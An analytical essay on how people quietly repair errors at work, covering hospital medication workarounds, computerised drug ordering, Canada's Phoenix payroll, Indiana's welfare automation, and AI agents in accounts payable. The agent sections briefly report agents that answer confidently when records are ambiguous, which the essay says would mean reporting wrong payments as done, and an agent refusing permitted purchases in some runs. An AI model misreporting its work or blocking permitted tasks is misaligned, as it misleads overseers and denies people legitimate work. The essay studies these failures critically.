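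Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) found that workarounds were far more common in the Netherlands, in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*. Trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses at four hospitals. The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly why. They used at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%), most often by not following the scanning procedure at all. The Dutch researchers counted any departure from the hospital's or ward's procedure, while the American figure covers only overrides in a log, so the two percentages don't show that the practice was spreading.

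The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. If nurses on the quieter wards used workarounds for half of their doses, nurses on the busier wards would use them for about 85%. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, which suggests that workarounds are not mainly a habit of either new or experienced nurses.

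In an earlier analysis of the same observations, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) report that the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. For instance, if 5% of administrations without a workaround contained an error, about 14% of those with a workaround would.

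It's hard to say how much of this the workarounds caused. A nurse in a hurry may skip the scan and also forget a dose, without one causing the other. Of the errors, 78% were omitted doses, 8% were drugs that nobody had ordered and 6% were wrong doses. Scanning is good at catching a wrong packet, but it does little to prevent omitted doses, because nobody picks up a packet to scan. The observers were ready to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, but never had to. The findings are good evidence that workarounds and errors occur together, but weaker evidence that stricter scanning would prevent most of the errors.

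Sometimes nurses face a risk either way. Debono and colleagues often saw nurses leave the computer cart outside the room of an infectious patient. This reduced the chance of carrying bacteria to the next bed but made it easier to give the wrong medicine. Nurses then compensated with further workarounds, such as having a colleague stand in the doorway and read out the electronic record. An auditor counting only departures from procedure would find two, though the second made the first safer.

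The reason for a workaround may matter more than whether one happened. In *When do Workarounds Help or Hurt Patient Outcomes?*, Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2019) found that on nursing units with fewer supply and equipment failures, more workarounds were associated with more pressure injuries, the sores that patients develop from lying too long in one position. This too is an association, but a plausible explanation is that when nurses have everything they need, they are more likely to use a workaround to skip the procedure than to get past a real obstacle. A manager therefore can't judge a workaround without knowing what, if anything, was blocking the work, and the records seldom include that.

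### Does quiet repair keep a bad process going?

Even a harmless fix can do damage in the long run by hiding the fault that made it necessary. Tucker and Edmondson describe a loop in which a problem appears, a nurse patches it and work continues, so the process seems stable. But patching takes time she could have used to fix the cause, and the satisfaction of coping makes her less inclined to involve anyone else, so the same problem comes back. Over the years nurses wear out and some leave, and managers may take the lack of complaints as a sign that things are going well.

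People who patch problems may also misjudge what caused them. For *Designed for Workarounds*, Tucker, Heisler, Janisse and a team of observers watched nurses and their supply departments at two hospitals and traced the causes of 120 failures. Staff tended to blame other workers for being careless, slow or incompetent. The researchers attributed nearly half of the failures to badly designed work, and another third mostly to supply departments that were poorly coordinated with each other and with what patients needed that day. When a nurse fetches a missing drug herself, neither she nor the pharmacy gets a chance to find out why it was missing.

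If this is right, automation could improve a process because it can't work around errors as people do. Suppose a clerk has spent years filling in from memory the order numbers missing from invoices. Software that rejects those invoices will cause a backlog and some angry phone calls, but the purchasing department will finally learn that its forms go out incomplete. An organisation that counted only the loss of the clerk's corrections would miss this benefit.

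Without a barcode scanner, a nurse who reads a torn label by eye and gives the medicine leaves no record that the label was torn. The barcode systems required nurses to enter a reason for every override, and hospital committees reviewed the totals. One group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines as a result, and changes to software and hospital policy reduced several of the workarounds. But the logs were only as informative as the reasons nurses gave, and no one could tell from "would not scan" whether to replace the scanner or the label.

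But exposing a fault helps only if somebody then removes it. In one of the Australian hospitals, all the staff on the ward could see a warning beside the name of every patient whose medicine was overdue. Each patient had a named nurse, so everyone could also see which nurse was responsible. Nurses described stress and a sense of failure, and worried that colleagues would think them lazy. The other hospital shared patients among a team and showed the warning only when somebody opened the patient's own record, and nurses there generally treated it as a useful reminder. Debono and colleagues observed nurses working around the warning by marking an overdue medicine as "delayed" to clear it. The display exposed lateness without reducing the workload that caused it, and it gave nurses a reason to make the record less accurate.

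*The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees’ Response to Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which nurses prepared to give medicines without knowing that two of the supplies they needed were missing. The results suggest that hospitals can get staff to speak up more by making failures harder to work around, provided that staff can easily reach the person responsible for the process. When that person was hard to reach, participants who faced a difficult workaround were less likely to choose one that complied with policy. Making workarounds harder without giving staff anyone to call could therefore lead them to replace a harmless workaround with a riskier one. The experiment couldn't show what nurses would do after months of calls that changed nothing.

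Tucker and Edmondson also put the responsibility on managers, who have the standing to settle problems between departments. They observed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the unit. They estimate that workarounds use up $256,000 of nursing time a year in a 200-bed hospital and argue that removing the causes could pay for itself, though they did not test this. Until someone does remove the causes, patients or customers suffer the effects of the exposed faults. A patient may not be able to wait a week for a drug while two departments argue about a form, though a supplier can probably wait that long for payment.

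The benefit also depends on whether the automation makes the fault visible. An AI agent that finds a missing order number in an old email and carries on has done first-order problem solving, much as the clerk did. The purchasing department won't learn that the number was missing unless the agent also reports it.

Some repairs don't point to a fault that anyone could remove. Tucker and Spear distinguish breakdowns in supply, which a hospital can in principle prevent, from changes in a patient's condition, which it can't. One nurse they followed was going to give a patient a diuretic when she saw the doctor in the corridor. She started a conversation to learn his latest thinking, and he cancelled the drug because he was worried about the patient's kidneys. She threw the syringe away and said, "We just got lucky." With a better system for passing on new orders, this one might have reached her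 in time, but the doctor gave it only because she stopped to ask.

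## What happened when earlier computer systems replaced this work?

Many American hospitals bought computerised physician order entry (CPOE) systems after the Institute of Medicine published a report on medical errors in 1999. The doctor types a drug order, the software checks it against information such as the patient's known allergies, and the order goes to the nurse and the pharmacy without anybody copying it out. Nurses therefore have less reason to stop doctors in the corridor and ask about the plan. CPOE is probably the best-studied example of software taking over steps where people had been catching mistakes. Canada's federal payroll and Indiana's welfare offices went through much larger changes, which auditors, economists and judges have since examined.

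### Drug ordering in Pittsburgh

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh moved all its wards to a commercial ordering system over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether this had reduced deaths among children transferred there from other hospitals, and found that the death rate had risen. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died.

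In an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo described how computerized order entry changed bedside care. Before the switch, a nurse could go to a drug cabinet and make up a medicine as soon as a doctor asked for it. Afterwards, staff had to wait for the doctor to enter the order, which could take 10 to 20 clicks for a child arriving in intensive care. If the child then got worse and needed something else, the doctor might find the record locked because a pharmacist was using it.

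Han and colleagues also blamed changes in the work of nurses and pharmacists. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports that a nurse had to activate each order before it reached the pharmacy, so nurses spent more time at computers and less with patients. The hospital had also centralised its pharmacy services. Before the switch, staff generally gave antibiotics and other urgent drugs within government-approved time limits. Afterwards, fewer than half of patients received critical antibiotics or infusions that support the circulation within those limits.

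Little of this is error absorption in the strict sense. The nurse at the cabinet was doing articulation work, fitting treatment to a child whose condition kept changing. Carcillo said that the system was made for a general ward, where a doctor usually knows which drug is needed and a short delay does little harm. Harmful drug effects also fell, as the hospital had intended when it bought the system. A hospital that looked only at medication errors would have been pleased with it. A month before Han's paper came out, *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management* (Upperman, Staley and Friend, 2005) had described the same rollout as a success.

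The rise in deaths could have other causes. The study covers one hospital and only five months after the switch, when staff were still getting used to the system. Those months also included the winter, whereas the 13 months before covered every season. But sicker children don't seem to explain the difference. The unadjusted odds of death were about 2.4 times as high after the switch, and when Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors linked to dying, the ratio rose to 3.3.

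The hospital changed other routines when it introduced the software, so the effects of the software are harder to separate from the effects of how it was introduced. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"*, replied that such problems were not limited to Pittsburgh, and that organisation and workflow mattered as well as the technology.

### The same kind of system elsewhere

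A children's hospital in Seattle then installed the same product, but its leaders first discussed the problems with their counterparts in Pittsburgh. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006) report in *Computerized provider order entry implementation* that, as a result of those talks, Seattle prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors could order the usual drugs faster. Staff kept a way of getting drugs outside the system in an emergency, and managers stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face. Deaths in the intensive care unit did not change over the next 13 months.

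The emergency route let staff in Seattle do roughly what the Pittsburgh nurse had done at the cabinet. Seattle's results are therefore fairly good evidence that the product did not have to raise the death rate, but weaker evidence about which precaution mattered, because the hospital took them all together. The two studies also followed different groups of children. The Pittsburgh study counted deaths among transferred patients, and the Seattle study counted deaths in intensive care.

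Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford did better still. After it introduced computerised ordering in November 2007, its adjusted death rate fell by 20% over 18 months, equivalent to about 36 fewer deaths, though the true fall could have been anywhere from about 1% to 40%. Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, told Merrill in *Study correlates CPOE with decreased mortality rates* that the time between ordering an urgent drug and giving it had improved by 20%, whereas in Pittsburgh urgent drugs had arrived later than before.

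Pittsburgh's six-day schedule alone probably doesn't explain its rise in deaths, because Stanford also switched all at once, in a launch that Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE* describes as "big-bang". The two hospitals differed more in preparation than in speed. Stanford had modified the commercial software to suit its own work, and Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford's team learned a great deal from other children's hospitals that used the same vendor's system. By then, staff in Pittsburgh had traced the causes of the rise in deaths there and reversed it.

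Stanford's result, like Pittsburgh's, compares one hospital before and after, so the objection that too much changed at once applies to both. In its announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), the hospital acknowledged that other improvements in patient care may have contributed. California Healthline's *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds* mentions changes in staffing and workflow.

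### What nurses and pharmacists still caught in Boston

Deaths are only a rough measure of errors. Bates and colleagues had counted errors directly in Boston some years earlier. In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998), they compared six hospital units before and after doctors began ordering by computer, counting only the serious errors that nobody intercepted. These fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. The count would include any serious errors that nurses no longer caught because of the software, so the fall is a net gain.

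The effect on patients was less clear. Preventable injuries fell by 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88 per 1,000 patient-days, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement was in errors that could have hurt someone but didn't.

Researchers in Boston also followed three medical units through four periods in different years, one before the system arrived and three after. Medication errors other than missed doses fell by 81%, from 142 to 26.6 per 1,000 patient-days. Most of this fall came with the first version of the software. Errors involving a known allergy dropped from ten in the first period to two in the other three combined.

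The software also caused errors. Something about the screens for ordering potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose, led to wrong doses. These made up 77 of the 134 errors in the first period after the switch and 101 of the 132 in the second, but hardly any reached patients. Dangerous errors that somebody caught rose from 15.8 per 1,000 patient-days before the system to 59.4 in its second period, while those that got through fell from 4.7 to 0.6. The hospital then revised the screens, and the potassium errors disappeared.

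If the hospital had seen that total errors had fallen by almost two thirds after the first version and decided it no longer needed people to check orders, many of the potassium orders might have reached patients. The hospital had time to correct its software because people were still catching the mistakes the software caused.

Later results suggest that such people remained useful. Today's Hospitalist also reports that in simulations at more than 200 hospitals, ordering systems missed a third of the potentially fatal orders. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website, summarises a study of hospitalised children in which serious errors that nobody intercepted became rarer, but dosing errors and overall injuries did not. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome of critically ill adult patients* found no significant change in deaths within a year. The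 evidence that these systems reduce errors is much stronger than the evidence that they save lives.

### Canada's pay advisers

The Canadian government's 40-year-old payroll software depended on pay advisers, specialists in each department who processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. Planners knew that advisers corrected errors, but they based the number of advisers a new system would need on how many employee files each adviser handled, 184 on average, so a file that needed three phone calls to get right counted the same as one that needed none.

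The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes the government's plan to centralise pay work. The government would eliminate about 1,200 adviser positions in 46 departments and agencies and replace them with 550 positions, including 460 advisers, at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Centralising the work was supposed to raise each adviser's load to 200 files, and new software called Phoenix would then raise it to at least 400. Employees would enter some of their own requests, such as overtime, and the software would automate much of the rest. Most of the expected saving of $70 million a year depended on these figures.

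The government moved the advisers' work to Miramichi before it switched on the new software, so some of the effects of losing experienced people can be seen separately from those of the software. Many of the advisers did not move. By July 2015, with the old payroll software still running, the new advisers could handle only about 150 files each, 18% fewer than their predecessors. The auditors attributed this largely to a lack of training and experience. Unfinished pay requests were already building up, and the advisers were complaining of stress.

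If each adviser handled 150 files, the centre would have needed about 1,230 advisers for the 184,000 employees it was due to serve. That is close to the number of positions the government was eliminating. The officials in charge knew about the shortfall, but they did not hire more advisers or lower the target of 400 files per adviser.

Phoenix went live in two waves, in February and April 2016, without many of its planned functions. IBM had estimated that building and introducing it would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. To fit the budget, officials removed or postponed more than 100 functions. One was processing retroactive pay, which an employee may be owed after standing in for a manager. Of 111 planned functions that the auditors checked, 30 were missing at launch. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

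The advisers therefore had more to do by hand than anybody had planned, and the centre had too few of them, many still new to the job. By June 2017, the government had over $520 million in outstanding pay errors, including overpayments and underpayments, and more than 494,500 pay requests waiting. About 51% of employees had an error in their pay on 19 April 2017, compared with 30% on 6 April 2016. Because 34 departments had already moved to Phoenix by the earlier date, these figures show that errors became more common over Phoenix's first year, but not how much more common they were than under the old system.

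The people who understood complicated pay had little say in the design. The department running the project, Public Services and Procurement Canada, did not draw on other departments' experience of difficult cases or let them review a full list of functions. It never completed the final round of testing by pay advisers. Officials also cancelled a pilot in one department because the software had major defects and they had no time to reschedule it. A consultant advised running the old system alongside the new one, but officials did not consider the advice before the launch.

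In January 2016, departments warned on their readiness checklists that hundreds of employees might be paid wrongly or not at all. But the February dashboards, which the project team compiled from such checklists, showed the departments as ready. The team could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the measures. Star and Strauss had described the same effect, in which a report's indicators hide the work behind them.

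The auditors called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". A separate *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (2018) added that the audit could list the missteps but "cannot explain why the failure happened". Public Services and Procurement Canada (2018) accepted the recommendations and said planners had vastly underestimated the project's complexity.

We can learn less from this audit about the loss of the old advisers than about the software, because the auditors did not examine the events that led to centralisation. The other 55 departments and agencies would be a useful comparison, because they kept about 800 advisers of their own but also had to use Phoenix. If their employees had just as many pay errors, the software would be the main cause, whereas far fewer errors would suggest that the loss of advisers was, provided that the two groups had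 equally complicated pay.

### Indiana's caseworkers

Families applying for benefits in Indiana used to have their own caseworker, who met them in person and guided them through the application. A caseworker who noticed a missing payslip could ask for it before the gap affected the family's benefits. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) studied what happened when the state replaced this arrangement with call centres and a computerised queue of tasks.

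The state had reasons to replace the old system, which Governor Mitch Daniels described as "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars". Officials worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and clients invited fraud, and in one case a caseworker had colluded with members of a church congregation to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. But Indiana's error rates for food stamps were only slightly above the national average, and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. Eubanks (2013), a critic of the Indiana project, also writes in *caseworkers vs computers* that clients of caseworkers face judgment, stigma and routine invasions of privacy, so some of them may have been glad to deal with a website.

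Under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract, about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM. IBM described a design that replaced 107 independent local offices with four service centres and satellite offices. Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, reported that the idea was for whoever answered a client's call to open the case on a computer and answer the questions. This works for anything in the file, but not for what a caseworker only remembers, such as that a client reads poorly and needs a phone call before every deadline.

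The new system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered, and clients who got through spoke to a different person each time. Many operators had too little training. Clients also had to resend documents that the local offices held only on paper. By December 2007 there were about 11,000 unprocessed documents, and by early 2009 there were nearly 283,000.

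Staff now often treated a mistake on a form as the client's refusal to cooperate, which was grounds for denial. The letters did not identify the mistake, so clients could not easily correct it. According to the state's later complaint against IBM, one woman missed an interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain, but lost her benefits anyway. A caseworker who knew her would probably have moved the appointment.

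Some call centre workers who had fallen behind recommended denying applications before the cases were finished, so that their work would look more timely. In a report on processing times, a wrongly denied application looks the same as a properly finished one unless the client appeals.

Wu and Meyer compared the automated counties with the others. One year after the switch, enrolment was 15% lower for food stamps, 24% lower for cash aid to families and 4% lower for Medicaid, which pays poor people's medical costs. They attribute the differences between programmes largely to the burden of renewal. Most people on Medicaid renewed once a year, but families on cash aid had to renew every six months and report every change of income, which gave them more chances to lose their benefits over a mistake that nobody helped to fix.

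Some of the fall in enrolment may have come from people who were not entitled to benefits, since those the new system deterred from applying tended to be less needy. But those who lost benefits at renewal tended to have lower incomes, less education and more disability, which would be unlikely if the system were mainly removing fraud.

The comparison between counties is much better evidence than a count of denials. Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms, cites Eubanks's later book for a total of more than a million denied applications. But that total includes applicants who did not qualify, and the recession of those years would have led more people to apply. Wu and Meyer's method accounts for a recession that affected the whole state. The automated counties had more manufacturing jobs, though, so the recession may have hit them harder. That would have raised their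 enrolment and made the fall look smaller than it was.

Similar projects had failed in other states, so bad management by IBM can't be the whole explanation either. Texas hired a different company, Accenture, to computerise decisions on children's health insurance, and cancelled the contract in 2007 after wrongly ending thousands of cases. Florida cut its welfare staff by 40% and asked more than 3,000 community partners to give applicants computer access. The Nation describes the results in both states as similar to Indiana's.

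Indiana ended its contract with IBM in December 2009. It kept some of the new technology but moved decisions back to local offices, where clients could see a caseworker again. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the formerly automated counties than in the others, so some of the people who had dropped out evidently had not returned.

The state and IBM sued each other in 2010. At the first trial, in 2012, Judge David Dreyer ruled that the state had not proved its case and blamed both sides. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he said, according to Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract* (2012), and he brought the amount the state owed IBM to $52 million. The Indiana Supreme Court held in 2016 that IBM had breached the contract. A trial judge then set the damages at $128 million, as the state's law firm announced in *State of Indiana Awarded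 $128 Million in IBM Case* (2017). The case ended when the Supreme Court left IBM owing more than $70 million after deducting unpaid fees (Insurance Journal, 2019).

The courts were deciding whether IBM had done what it was paid for. They found that it had performed badly, but their rulings leave open whether replacing caseworkers would have failed under a better contractor.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

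All three designs worked best for cases that arrived complete and stayed the same. Pittsburgh's relied on the doctor already knowing which drugs the child would need. Phoenix needed accurate and timely data from every department, and Indiana's call centres needed applications with every document attached. People had been handling the cases that didn't fit, often because they knew the patient, the pay rules or the family. The new designs made this harder for them, or moved the work to people who knew less.

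But each organisation changed several things within a short time. Pittsburgh introduced new software in six days and centralised its pharmacy, though nobody reported cuts in nursing staff. Canada lost experienced advisers, launched unfinished software and shortened the gap between the two waves from seven months to two. Indiana gave most of its welfare staff a new employer, new tasks and new technology. The loss of repairs is therefore only one possible cause of any problems that followed.

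To separate the effects of new software from those of losing experienced people, a researcher would want to compare a workplace that got the software and kept its people with one that lost its people and kept the old software. The hospitals in Seattle and Boston roughly fit the first description, and deaths held steady in one while errors fell in the other. Miramichi in 2015 lost its people but kept its old software, and its work slowed down. This suggests that losing experienced people does damage even without bad software, and that good software does less harm, or none, when people can still step in. But the results from a payroll centre and a children's hospital are too different to combine into an estimate of how much each cause contributed.

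These cases also cannot show how often automation goes wrong. Phoenix and Indiana are well documented because they failed badly enough to bring in auditors and judges, and an office that automated its payroll without trouble would not have drawn that scrutiny. Even for the failures, the most important number is missing, which is how many mistakes the nurses, advisers and caseworkers used to catch. Pittsburgh's researchers could go back to death records and Indiana's economists to lists of benefit recipients, but nobody had counted the mistakes that were caught.

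## What happens to the fixes when an AI agent takes over?

Accounts offices are a good place to study individual repairs because the work has written rules and companies are already handing it to AI agents. Forrester, which sells research on business software, reports in *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* that some companies now let agents do parts of accounts payable (paying suppliers' bills) from end to end with little human help. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) studied how people did the same work on paper.

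In the summer of 1979, Lucy Suchman of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto studied an office that paid the bills for several facilities of a large corporation. The procedure had seven steps. Copies of each purchase order went to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounts office. The receiving department ticked off the goods as they arrived. When the invoice came, a clerk matched it with the order and the receiving record, checked the prices, quantities and tax, and paid it if everything agreed. Then the clerk filed the papers behind a copy of the cheque.

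Suchman taped a clerk and her supervisor dealing with an overdue invoice that didn't fit this procedure. The invoice covered items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The office's copy of the order was missing. The receiving department had ticked off all eight items, but the paid file contained invoices for only items 3 and 8. The office seemed to owe money for items 1, 2, 4 and 5 as well, but the supplier said the overdue invoice was the last one.

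The supervisor searched the folder of past payments and asked whether the missing order might be in the "problem pile", a stack of papers on a shelf. Meanwhile the clerk reread the documents she had and noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only page 2. The tax on it was $117, far too much for the goods listed there. At a sales tax of 6%, that would be the tax on $1,950 of goods. She worked out that items 1, 2, 4 and 5 must have been on page 1, and that the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to phone the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the missing page.

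Suchman explains that in such a case the office pays as though its record were complete and fills in the documents afterwards. She doesn't regard this as faking, since the clerk and supervisor had established what the office owed. But an auditor who opened the file later would see orderly papers and no sign of the search.

She concluded that full automation of this work was "neither possible nor desirable". Her claim that it was impossible now looks weak. Apart from the phone calls, the clues were all on paper, and a current agent with scans of the file could probably make the clerk's deduction. Her warning to designers still applies. She argued that if they treat a procedure as a list of steps, people have to do the interpreting before anything enters the system.

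### Six repairs to one invoice

The following example is constructed. A company runs several laundries, and a contractor looks after the pumps. In April the contractor sends an invoice for £5,200, made up of £1,400 for the quarterly service, £800 for an emergency visit in March and £3,000 for a new motor. The clerk who handles it has been there for nine years, and she makes six repairs:

- The invoice has no order number, so she looks up the job and adds it.
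- She remembers paying for the March visit. The contractor has billed it again under a new invoice number, and she strikes it out.
- The service usually costs £700. She phones the contractor, who finds that somebody entered it twice.
- An engineer told her in the canteen that the new motor overheats and he wants it replaced. She holds the £3,000.
- The contractor has billed the work to "Unit 4", its old name for a building that the company now calls Unit 6. She charges the right laundry.
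- The contractor mentions on the phone that it has new billing software. She warns the clerk at the next desk to watch for old jobs billed twice.

The company pays £700 that week instead of £5,200. Few real invoices would need all six repairs, but a clerk could easily make each of them within a month.

Suppose an agent reads the invoices, searches the order system and the payment ledger, and pays whatever it accepts. It can send queries by email but can't phone anyone. For each repair, either the agent makes it, someone else has to, or nobody does.

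| Repair | What the clerk relied on | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|
| Add the order number | The order system | The agent does it |
| Strike out the March visit | Her memory of paying for it | The agent does it, from the ledger |
| Query the service charge | Past bills and a phone call | Moves to whoever answers the agent's email |
| Hold payment for the motor | A remark in the canteen | Disappears |
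| Charge the right laundry | Knowing about the new numbering | Moves to a laundry manager, if one notices |
| Warn the next clerk | The same phone call | Disappears |

The agent may well be better than the clerk at finding the duplicate. It can compare the March visit with every payment in the ledger, whereas she remembers only the payments she handled and would have missed this duplicate if she had been on leave. If the invoice arrives electronically, the agent also doesn't have to type in the amounts, so it can't mistype them.

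Fixes that pass to someone else are less certain to happen. If the agent emails the site manager to ask whether £1,400 is right, he has to find out what the service normally costs, and he may just approve it to clear his inbox. The charge to the wrong laundry appears in that laundry's monthly costs, where its manager might query it, but might not read far enough to see it.

The clerk kept back £4,500. On its own, the agent makes a third of the repairs but keeps back only £800, which is a smaller share of the money. If the site manager answers correctly, it keeps back £1,500. These proportions depend on invented figures, and what happens to each repair also depends on how the work is set up. If the engineer had logged his complaint in a system that the agent searched, the agent could have kept back the £3,000, as the clerk did.

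### Information the agent never gets

The payment for the motor goes through because nobody put the engineer's remark anywhere that the agent looks. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, tested a milder version of this problem, in which the missing fact was somewhere in the company's systems. They generated a fictional company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, and asked agents eight questions about it. One was what credit a customer was owed for poor service. The contract record showed 0%, but the right answer was 15%. On one call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to 15, and had said that this wasn't in the paperwork yet.

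Twelve agents tried this question three times each and got it right in 10 of 36 attempts. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, was right every time on all four questions that depended on a remark in a call. A strong agent can therefore find a promise that was never written into the contract if somebody recorded the conversation, but the canteen has no recordings. The test was also probably easier than real life, because a program had inserted each remark and worded it as an exact rule.

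The agents did worst when several records looked equally good and none was labelled as the right one, such as three renewal offers when the customer had signed only one. On the two questions of this kind, the agents were right once in 72 attempts. The four strongest agents searched less on these questions than on the others, and always gave an answer. An accounts agent that behaved this way would pay against the wrong contract and report the job as done.

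Some rules are written down but scattered across documents. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must decide what to do when an invoice doesn't match its order. One document may allow differences under €250 for preferred suppliers, while another sends anything involving medical equipment to a compliance review, whatever the amount. A third may explain that one subsidiary assigns such cases by plant instead of by product.

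The researchers, who work for the software company SAP Signavio, also tested agents on ten invented purchase requests. Agents without the company's rules handled 30% correctly. Depending on the model, agents that searched the company's documents handled 70% or 80% correctly, and agents that used a curated collection of single rules handled 88% or 95% correctly. In one request, an employee asked for notebooks but left out the cost centre, the code for the department that pays. The agent with document search approved the request because it had searched for passages about notebooks, and the rule that every purchase needs a cost centre was in a finance policy. The test was small and its models are now old, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

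Curating rules helps only with rules that somebody knows about. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) notes that the engineers who build agents usually have no direct access to informal rules or to how people handle exceptions, so they may automate only the visible part of a task. At the laundry company, an engineer could read every policy and still not learn that "Unit 4" means Unit 6.

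### Conversations and pauses

The clerk and supervisor in Suchman's recording described what they were finding as they went, so each could follow the other's search and join in. People can also help without being asked. *Vignette 1*, a summary of fieldwork by Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock at a catering firm, describes an office where staff handling invoices could see and overhear one another's work. They also stamped and initialled each invoice as it went round, so a colleague could see almost at a glance what had already happened to it. An agent's log may be more complete than a set of stamps, but colleagues won't learn what is in it just by sitting nearby.

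People may also talk to each other less when they use AI. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office and professional workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI. After imagining tasks with AI, they were less inclined to ask colleagues for help, especially with brainstorming. They were more inclined to ask when colleagues could see the AI use in a shared workspace. These are intentions in imagined scenarios, so they may not match what people do at work.

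Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It found that they now asked Claude first when they had questions they would once have taken to colleagues. One of them said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." In *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that an engineering leader at the company later said some staff had felt lonely using its coding tool because they dealt with coworkers less.

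None of this research counted errors. But when someone asks Claude instead of a colleague, the colleague loses a chance to spot a mistake that the questioner didn't know about. Fewer questions also mean fewer interruptions, though, and interruptions can cause errors. The people in these studies were also still at work. If an agent replaces the clerk altogether, the engineer no longer has anyone in accounts to complain to over lunch.

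The clerk also had time to stop a payment before it went out. Suppose the company pays its bills on Thursdays, the invoice arrives on Monday, and the engineer complains on Wednesday. She can still stop the payment. An agent that pays the invoice on Monday can't, even if the engineer enters his complaint in the right system.

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform on which people connect language models to email, databases and other services. In 1,592 of them (27%), the model's output could reach an outside service without passing any check that the researchers could detect.

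A company can easily tell its agent to wait until Thursday, but people who no longer handle invoices have little reason to look at them before then.

### One misreading, thousands of invoices

Suppose ten clerks each process 1,000 invoices a year, and each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule. On average, 500 invoices will be wrong. If an agent processes all 10,000 and has the same 5% chance of misunderstanding the rule, the average is still 500, but the agent will get either all of the invoices wrong or none.

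The clerks' mistakes are easier to notice. The chance that some clerks misunderstand the rule while others get it right is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In those cases, two clerks will eventually treat the same supplier differently, and the supplier or a colleague may ask why. When one agent does all the work, the invoices are all consistent, so the mistake can look like company policy.

This calculation exaggerates the contrast. Clerks who learned the rule from the same supervisor tend to misunderstand it in the same way. Agents also don't always repeat the same mistake. In the SAP Signavio test, an overly broad rule that software had drawn from the documents led the agent to refuse permitted purchases, but only in some runs. A shared mistake is also quicker to correct. Kirchdorfer and colleagues point out that if a company lowers its tolerance for mismatched invoices from €250 to €100, it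 can change one rule in the shared collection for all its agents, whereas a manager would have to tell ten clerks and rely on them to remember.

Adding a second agent may not be enough to catch the first one's mistakes. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues from theory and simulations that extra agents add little independent judgment when they make the same errors, and that agents tend to treat a condensed summary as authoritative. Suppose the first agent summarises the contractor's bill as "annual pump service, £1,400", leaving out the word "quarterly". The price sounds reasonable for a year's work, and even an agent that does well in tests of catching errors couldn't recover the missing word from the summary. A second agent that reads the original invoice, or looks up the £700 price in past bills, has a much better chance of catching the mistake.

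Mistakes can also be hard to trace. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) warns that an error in one step of a workflow may spread unnoticed and only show up later as a symptom. At the laundry company, the symptom might be a manager asking in June why Unit 4 has gone over budget.

### When the clerk leaves

People can easily overestimate how much of the clerk's nine years of experience exists only in her head. Neither person in Suchman's recording remembered what had happened to the order, so they reconstructed it from papers, which an agent could also read. Their experience was more useful for knowing where to look and whom to phone.

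But some of what experienced people know isn't in any file. One person interviewed at Anthropic called this the "cold start problem" and said there was "a lot of intrinsic information" about the team's code that Claude didn't have by default. It was often easier to do the job than to explain it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) uses the phrase "institutional knowledge tax" for the time senior engineers spend supplying context that agents can't infer.

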